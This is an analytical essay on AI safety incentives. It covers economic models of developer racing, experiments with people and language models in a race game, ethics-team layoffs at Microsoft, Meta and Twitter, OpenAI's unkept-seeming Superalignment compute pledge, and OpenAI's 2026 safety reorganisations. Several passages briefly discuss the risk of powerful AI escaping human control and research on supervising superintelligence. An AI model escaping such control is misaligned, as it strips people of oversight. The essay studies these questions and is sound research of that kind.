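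The level of danger also affects whether the prize for speed or the harm developers ignore contributes more to racing. In the baseline, removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if developers already count all the harm from their own research, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so no single percentage is correct. Gan's average of the two percentages is 65% in the baseline and 44% in the lower-danger case, where the ignored harm is the larger cause.

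His common rule maximises the developers' joint value and leaves out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe. Including those losses would strengthen the case for caution, but including the public's benefits from earlier AI would weaken it.

### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

If only one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If one developer instead takes the milder step of cutting capability research to 10% of its compute, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

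By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to roughly one in a hundred. This supports Anthropic's statement to investors that it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. But a developer can use the same argument to excuse almost any speed, since it can always point to rivals that have not slowed down.

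How rivals respond to one developer's restraint is one of the less certain results. They may slow down because an opponent that has dropped far behind is no longer a threat, or speed up because the prize is now easier to win. Which effect is stronger for a small change depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of a company's value, and Gan's baseline assumes a relative size at which the two effects exactly balance. A modest change to that assumption could make one developer's restraint look better or worse.

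In September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. The audits could reduce risk by making developers do more safety work, and he uses the 53.6% in the table above to show how large this effect might be. But the model does not cover how well audits work, or the possibility that an auditor could affect speed by persuading a board to delay a dangerous release.

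Catastrophe is also more likely in the model when more developers race. With two, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81%. Perhaps the most unexpected result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Gan accepts that real publication comes with delays, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals could use the findings. The last objection is serious because his model contains no foreign rivals.

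### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in each round, without knowing the other's choice for that round.

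A safe move advanced the player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both played safe and 2 units each if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

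A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. Losers faced no such risk and kept what they had earned in each round.

The table shows the average earnings that two simple strategies would yield under the rules and compares them with participants' choices from the second round on.

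| Maximum risk | Earnings each if both always play safe | Earnings each if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, pairs would have earned far more by always playing safe than by always playing unsafe, yet more than half of their choices were unsafe. Playing unsafe is tempting because, in a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. Even at the 90% level, that move carries only a 10% risk and raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

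Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. For a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

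Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title, but the statistical support for this finding is weaker. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, but not significantly so. Fear of falling behind is a plausible motive, but confirming the finding would require a new experiment designed to test it.

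Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. The stakes were also small, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Executives who set safety budgets have more time and advice, and others would bear much of the harm from their mistakes.

The finding on imitation still adds to Gan's model, in which developers calculate their best response to their rivals. If executives behave at all like the participants, they could copy a rival's visible cut to safety even if their own incentives had not changed. Imitation could also spread caution, since participants were more likely to play safe after an opponent had done so.

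### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Each model tended to play in a few typical ways, while people's play varied much more.

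Falling behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal is a side effect of the rules, because players who often choose unsafe moves are more likely to take the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position barely affected its choices.

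Small changes in the instructions had much larger effects. In the models given this test, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions that required it to update the state of the race after a move. These results are exploratory and are poor evidence of how companies behave, but they suggest that anyone using language models to simulate an AI race should first check that the models can follow the game.

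### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can also encourage companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, that use the model in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a fine.

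The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm decides whether to pay for further safety training of its own version. Finally, the firms compete for customers. More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each additional amount helps less than the last.

Tsoy finds that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Suppose three firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, a reduction in one firm's accident costs is then worth about 1.7 times as much to that firm as to the industry, because part of its gain is profit taken from the other two. In the shared-loss example, by contrast, a developer received only a third of the industry's gain.

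In the same three-firm case, the firms spend more than is best for industry profits, but the formulas imply that they still spend less than would be best for them and their customers together. This comparison leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The supplier has a weaker incentive because its safety training benefits all the firms, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. It may therefore spend too little, even when the firms would together be willing to pay for more. Having many customers reduces this problem, because the supplier can collect fees from all of them for the same training. Stronger competition among the firms can also lower total safety spending, since it reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard would raise safety spending, but a very strict one might drive the supplier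 out of the market.

Tsoy and Gan reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about who bears the loss from an accident. In Tsoy's model, the firm whose chatbot fails bears the loss, and its rivals benefit. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one developer destroys them all, so being safer than a rival brings no advantage. Tsoy's model also has no race to finish first, so safety work never makes a firm lose its lead. Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, so no rival can release a better model sooner. It covers frequent, limited errors and excludes catastrophes.

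Each set of assumptions fits part of a frontier developer's business. Customers can notice when a model gives bad advice or leaks their data, and they can switch to a rival, so competition should support spending to prevent such problems. Customers are much less able to judge whether a developer has done enough research to keep its next model under control. Gan's assumptions fit that research better, and a developer that spends more on it than its rivals do can expect little reward from the market.

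## The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

AI companies came closest to a real downturn between mid-2022 and early 2023, when interest rates rose, technology shares fell and large companies laid off staff. By March 2023, the technology industry had cut more than 300,000 jobs in a little over a year, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). Microsoft, Meta and Twitter each closed a small team that examined the ethics of its products.

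The pressure differed between companies. Meta's share price and profits were falling, as Fortune (2022) reported, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned of possibly one of the worst downturns in recent history. Microsoft was still growing but expected its slowest revenue growth in years, according to DW (2023). In *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, its chief executive, Nadella (2023), announced 10,000 job cuts, under 5% of the workforce, and a $1.2 billion charge for the reorganisation. He also promised to keep hiring in strategic areas and described AI as the next major wave of computing.

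### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team helped product designers apply them. For example, the team created a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might harm people.

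In October 2022, a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people, and most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in Microsoft. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the decision. He told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly, and that much of the team would move as a result. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023, the team's remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was closing it.

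Montgomery's remarks are unusually direct evidence of a motive because he made them in private, though a manager delivering bad news may find it easier to blame his superiors. The timing also suggests speed mattered more than savings. The team lost most of its members three months before Microsoft announced its mass layoffs, although the company had made smaller cuts in July and October, according to GeekWire.

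The closure can't have saved much money. If each of the seven remaining members cost $500,000 a year, a generous assumption, Microsoft saved $3.5 million a year. By then, it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

The team had limited influence even before it closed. In 2022, its members wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. They had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. They warned of damage to Microsoft's brand and proposed that the company block prompts naming living artists and set up a marketplace to sell those artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo.

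### Microsoft's claim to have enlarged its other teams

Microsoft argued that it had moved its work on responsible AI, its term for making AI fair, safe and accountable, rather than reduced it. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), published two months after the closure, the company said it had invested in the team responsible for selling access to OpenAI's models and had moved ethics specialists into product research and design. It then closed what was left of the ethics and society team, affecting seven people. It compared the new arrangement to its approach to privacy and security, where specialists work throughout the company.

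According to Microsoft, nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at that point, but only 129 did so full time. Earlier statements that "hundreds" of employees worked on these issues were accurate only if they included people with other duties. The closure affected seven people, about 2% of everyone with responsible-AI duties and about 5% of the full-time staff, so responsible AI may have lost no larger a share of its people than the rest of Microsoft. This comparison is rough because Microsoft counted its staff after the layoffs and may have cut or added other responsible-AI jobs in the meantime.

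The company also promised to hire more people and assign more of them to the work full time. A year later, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) listed more than 400 people working on responsible AI, an increase of 16.6% in the second half of 2023. More than half did so full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). That means more than 200 full-time staff, at least 55% more than in May 2023.

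By its own count, Microsoft kept its promise. But Bloomberg Law reports that the new members included existing employees as well as new hires, so some of the growth came from giving people new duties. The count also doesn't measure whether the new members had the time or authority to change a product before release, which was the closed team's main purpose.

*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, disputed how much the larger number meant. It assumed the equivalent of 300 full-time staff and compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, which gave a share of at most about 4%. It also objected that much of the work was quality control or had nothing to do with safety, such as speeding up discoveries in the natural sciences. That example is weak, because Microsoft listed such discoveries as a goal of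 a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models, not as the work of its 400 staff. The 4% is still a useful indication of scale, but without an earlier figure it does not show whether the share rose or fell.

Microsoft has since published more about its reviewers' workload. In the year to June 2026, they carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features and supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). These figures are better evidence of working capacity than a headcount, though they don't show how often a review delayed or stopped a release.

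### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's engineers and ethicists assessed the possible harms of new products and of changes to Facebook and Instagram. Reports of its size range from about 20 people to two dozen. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, a spokesperson said Meta remained committed to the team's goals but preferred teams that each handled a specific issue.

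Most members of the disbanded Meta team were to do similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them jobs, according to a CNET report in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. Six months later, Meta told Bove that most were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. If so, Meta saved little on salaries, and the cut mainly reduced the members' independence.

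Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, thought that moving ethics specialists into product teams could help if Meta and Microsoft were serious about it. Specialists who join a project early can change a design before it becomes expensive to alter. But they may depend on a manager with a launch date to meet, which makes objecting riskier for them than for a central team.

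Two months after the team closed, Meta laid off 11,000 employees, 13% of its workforce, including an entire 50-person research team called Probability, as VentureBeat reported. Probability worked on technical matters such as ranking, chip design and more efficient machine learning. Its removal is evidence that Meta was closing research groups more generally and had not singled out those that worked on ethics.

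### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter made the harshest cut. Chowdhury's team of 18 studied whether the platform's algorithms treated users fairly. It had corrected a photo-cropping tool that appeared to favour white faces, and had offered prizes to outsiders who could find bias in Twitter's systems. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off all but one member of the team, according to a Washington Post report republished by Prasashan.

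According to Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)*, Musk had paid $44 billion for Twitter, more than many analysts thought it was worth, and planned to cut about 3,700 of its 7,000 jobs. If those cuts had been spread evenly, eight or nine people would have remained on the ethics team. By March 2023, Twitter had cut three-quarters of its workforce, which would still have left four or five people on the team if spread evenly.

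The company did not respond to reporters who asked about the team. Chowdhury's explanation had little to do with money. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, she said that some people misunderstood ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. She had an obvious interest, but other cuts fit her explanation. Duffy reported for CNN, in *'It's an especially bad time'*, that Twitter also eliminated teams that worked on human rights, public policy and security.

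Most of the work seems to have ended with the team. Its members had been studying political bias and hurried to publish months of research before Musk took control. According to ForkLog, Joan Deitchman, a senior manager on the team, wrote after the layoffs that its research on how algorithms amplify posts and its work on tools for ethical AI were gone. Unlike Meta and Microsoft, Twitter did not claim to have moved the work elsewhere.

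### Whether companies cut ethics staff harder

Other companies made similar cuts. Twitch, a streaming service owned by Amazon, laid off its responsible-AI team in March 2023 and, according to the Prasashan text, moved other employees who had worked on responsible AI to different topics. Google cut some responsible-AI jobs when its parent company, Alphabet, laid off more than 12,000 people. Google would not disclose how many of these jobs it cut, and said it was still investing in its responsible-AI teams.

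| Team | Size | Closure | Job losses in the team | Company-wide layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 20 to 24 | September 2022 | Few, by Meta's account | 13% |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | 18 | November 2022 | All but one | About half at first, later three-quarters |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 in 2020, 7 from October 2022 | March 2023 | Up to 7 at closure | Under 5% |
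| Twitch, responsible AI | A handful | March 2023 | All | About 16% |

The ethics teams fared worse than their companies as a whole, but this comparison exaggerates how badly companies treated ethics work. Managers often make layoffs by closing whole teams. If a company with 100 teams of equal size closed five of them, it would have cut 5% of its staff, but those five teams would have lost everyone. Journalists also wrote about the ethics teams that closed and had less reason to write about those that survived.

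A fair test of whether the layoffs fell disproportionately on ethics and safety staff would count all such staff at each company before and after. Microsoft's figures come closest to this, and they don't clearly show a disproportionate cut. The evidence is stronger at Twitter and Twitch, which removed nearly all of the specialists and did not replace them with a comparable group.

The cuts affected only dozens of responsible-AI staff in total, according to a Financial Times survey that Creatori di Futuro republished as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. But a few departures can remove most of a small team's capacity. A former employee of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said that its layoffs included one of the only people working full time on fairness in machine learning, which derailed a new working group on the subject.

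None of these companies had promised to keep a team of a certain size, so the closures do not count as broken promises. Twitch had told users it was committed to leading in fair recommendations, but the statement was too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

### Saving money and racing to release chatbots

Chowdhury told the Washington Post that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center" and that many were thinking only of the short term. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team and left in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper, thought companies simply wanted to win a race.

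The closures at Meta and Twitter came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so they cannot have been responses to its success. Twitch blamed the economy for its layoffs and had little at stake in the competition over chatbots, so its cuts are the most likely to have been made simply to save money. Meta later broke up a separate Responsible AI team. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* infers that Meta did this mainly to catch up in generative AI, though Meta did not give that reason.

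At Microsoft, the two motives are much harder to separate. In his memo, Nadella announced lower costs and continued investment in strategic areas as parts of one plan. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, so any delay to its AI products looked expensive. Its position resembled that of the American metal mines where injuries rose with the price of metal. Microsoft faced this pressure from a boom in AI while the rest of its business was slowing.

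The closure of these teams is also limited evidence about safety research at frontier developers, because the teams dealt mainly with bias, harm to users and product reviews, and much less with the risk that a powerful AI system might escape human control. Bias and offensive output can embarrass a company much sooner than a loss of control could. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could become aggressive, and the company limited the length of conversations. Microsoft had shrunk its ethics team four months earlier, but there is no evidence that a larger team would have prevented the problem.

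## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The companies that closed ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 had not promised a fixed amount of support. Ten months after the pledge, OpenAI closed the team at the centre of that research. The company was growing throughout this period, so a slump can't explain the closure.

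### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote it and were to lead the new team. They said superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. Developers train current models partly by having people rate their answers, which fails once an AI's work is too complex for people to judge.

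The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that the system was trustworthy, and then run it on a vast scale to work on aligning superintelligence. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of OpenAI's alignment team joined the effort.

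The plan needed many chips, and OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to alignment. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this meant 20% of all the compute OpenAI could use at the time or had ordered. He said the pledge was far more than three times what the company had been investing in alignment, and he expected the team to get more if it had a good plan for using it.

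### Refused requests and the team's closure

The Superalignment team never received anything close to a fifth of OpenAI's compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about six people familiar with the team's work. The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and had no chips set aside for it. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for spare capacity, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

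The team still produced some research. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, much as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, when he and other board members voted to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this. The team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source disputed their account, saying the trouble had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right, but if the trouble did begin earlier, the board crisis can't be its original cause.

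Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

### The evidence for a shortfall

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance against OpenAI. They also had good reason to hide their names, because the company required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares in this way and was changing the documents.

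Leike is the most important witness to speak under his own name. In posts on 17 May 2024, quoted by CNN (2024), he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. His posts confirm the shortage but do not show how large it was.

Two years later, the New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it with the law scholar Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If that percentage counts chips, the team's share of the computing work was even smaller, because older chips are slower. The New Yorker's sources may overlap with Kahn's, so the two reports may not be independent. But together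 with Leike's statement, they make it very likely that the team received far less than a fifth.

### What the 20% could mean

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording didn't say when the team would get the compute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

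Many readers also misunderstood the total. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. Wiblin introduced it as over 20% of the company's computational resources, without a cutoff date.

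The table shows how much these readings differ. It assumes that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of computing a year, and that its capacity then doubled annually, reaching 800 units in the fourth year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
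| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

OpenAI's wording could mean either a fifth of its chips or a fifth of one year's computing. If all the chips together provide 100 units of computing a year, the first interpretation amounts to 20 units every year, and the second to 20 units in total over four years.

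Suppose the team used 2 units in its first year and no other team worked on the problem. OpenAI would be 18 units short if it owed a fifth of its 2023 capacity every year, 3 units short if it owed 5 units a year, and one unit ahead of schedule if it had planned to provide most of the compute at the end. So nobody could prove a breach when the team closed in May 2024. OpenAI had until July 2027 and could say that the large allocation was still to come. A yearly minimum would have ruled out this excuse.

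A slow start was defensible. Some of the promised chips were still on order, and Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing method was ready to run at scale. But the team later asked for more compute than OpenAI would give it, so a lack of projects can't fully explain the shortfall.

As OpenAI's compute grew, its original promise also became easier to keep. In the example, the 17 units left to the fourth year would take up only about 2% of OpenAI's compute that year. Delaying the allocation would therefore have made the sacrifice much smaller, even if OpenAI eventually delivered every unit.

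### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to honour its commitment. He said the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this on 1 August in a post reproduced by NDTV.

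OpenAI was right that the compute was not for the Superalignment team alone. Its 2023 announcement called the team its main bet in basic research but said that many teams would contribute. In Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike first said the compute was for his team's effort, then said it was for the wider effort to align superintelligence. He also told Wiblin at the time that his team might develop a method and another team might use much of the compute to scale it up. The Superalignment team's shortage of compute therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

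But the reply also changed the purpose of the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to aligning superintelligence and said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. A commitment to safety across the whole company could also include filters against misuse and tests of new products, much of which OpenAI would have paid for anyway.

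Suppose OpenAI was already using 15 of its 100 units of compute to make its products safe. It could meet the broader commitment by adding 5 units, but the original commitment required another 20 for superintelligence. If other teams had used the missing compute for superintelligence research, OpenAI could have answered its critics by saying so.

### The safety staff who left in 2024

OpenAI also lost many of the people who could have used the compute. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, estimated that the number of employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. He described people "individually giving up" and said his own concerns had begun before the board crisis.

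Those who left included Collin Burns, the lead author of the December 2023 paper, and John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI. In May, Schulman had seemed likely to take over the Superalignment work, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post tracking the departures.

Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and he said he could not speak for everyone who had left. He also acknowledged that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could do similar research. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems". Closing the Superalignment team evidently did not end the research, but the departures left far fewer experienced people to do it. They may also have reduced the pressure on OpenAI to provide the compute, since fewer researchers remained to ask for it.

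### Why the team did not get its compute

A shortage of chips partly explains the refusals, since OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse requests if it had idle chips. But the shortage affected every team, so it doesn't explain why a team that had been publicly promised compute lost out. The promise mattered most during a shortage, because the team wouldn't have needed it if there had been enough chips for everyone.

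Demand for compute from products and new models explains more. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that many of OpenAI's newer employees had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, while the earlier staff had come from AI research and safety. The team's research competed for chips with products and new models, as safety research does at Anthropic. The quarterly budget made it easy for managers to favor products and new models, because they could delay a four-year promise a few months at a time without ever deciding to break it. No public record shows where the refused compute went, so this explanation relies heavily on the testimony of people who left.

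Internal politics may explain why the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever helped to dismiss the chief executive. Sutskever's team then had to compete for chips without him. If the source who dated the shortage to the team's first months is right, it began before the dismissal.

OpenAI's best defence is that it changed its research plan. After Leike's posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and closer ties between safety and capability work. Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theories about future ones. OpenAI also moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Several safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake, partly because it can set safety staff against their colleagues.

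That argument reasonably supports closing the team, but it does little to justify refusing the team compute in the preceding months, when the original plan was still official policy. Moving the researchers to other teams also didn't require OpenAI to give them fewer chips.

OpenAI's conduct meets most of the conditions for a self-interested retreat. The promise was clear about its purpose but not its schedule, so outsiders can show that OpenAI weakened it, but not yet that OpenAI spent less than it promised. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI replaced a narrow and expensive purpose with a broad one that ordinary product safety could help to satisfy. The broader version was cheaper to keep, and OpenAI offered it only after journalists and senators had asked about the original.

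The team most likely didn't get its compute because products and new models competed for the same chips, and after Sutskever lost power, nobody on the team had enough influence to defend its share. If so, the financial pressure came from the cost of keeping up with rivals, and OpenAI withheld the compute while its total supply was growing.

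## OpenAI in 2026: reorganised safety teams and paused training before a share sale

OpenAI was a growing private company when it refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute. In 2026, it was still growing, but its losses exceeded its revenue and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That year, it reorganised its safety staff and dismissed three safety researchers. It also paused some of its most valuable training for safety reasons, which it had never done before.

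### The share sale and the losses behind it

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a share sale, a week after Anthropic announced its own plans. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that the company was under pressure to show it could generate enough cash to match its March valuation of $852 billion.

OpenAI expected to burn cash (spend more than it took in) for years. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* cited a projected burn of up to $115 billion through 2029. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* cited $85 billion for 2028 alone, even if sales doubled that year. The two projections are hard to reconcile because the second would leave at most $30 billion for all the other years. The $115 billion figure is probably an older estimate.

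At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering delaying the share sale because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman confirmed in September that the sale had moved to 2027. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and reports that the markets were not the reason for the delay. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connects the longer wait with concern about AI safety. That concern may have prolonged the delay but probably didn't start it, because OpenAI was considering 2027 before its security incident in July.

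OpenAI then turned to private investors while AI shares were falling. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early November, it had received only about $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A week later, the total reached $15 billion, Interfax-Ukraine reported in *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

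In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even that quarter, so OpenAI is more likely to run short of cash. The new $15 billion would cover only about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate. But OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, and its revenue had grown by about 50% in one quarter, so it was not short of cash yet.

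OpenAI has still not set a date for the sale. In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said it would go public when it felt the time was right. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reported that the company was preparing to do so in 2027.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI closed its video app, Sora. It also changed several teams that worked on safety or the company's purpose. In February, it closed its Mission Alignment team, which promoted its stated mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. In July, it moved its safety work back into its research division, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

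The most disputed change was to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

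OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that, as far as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Engadget apologised for its first version of the story. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its own article on 18 August.

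Both sides accept that several leaders now divide the work by subject and that Scandinaro has moved on, but they disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still make up a Preparedness team. This matters if nobody has the time and authority to judge all of a model's dangers together before release. OpenAI says that duty falls to Jain, who is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work.

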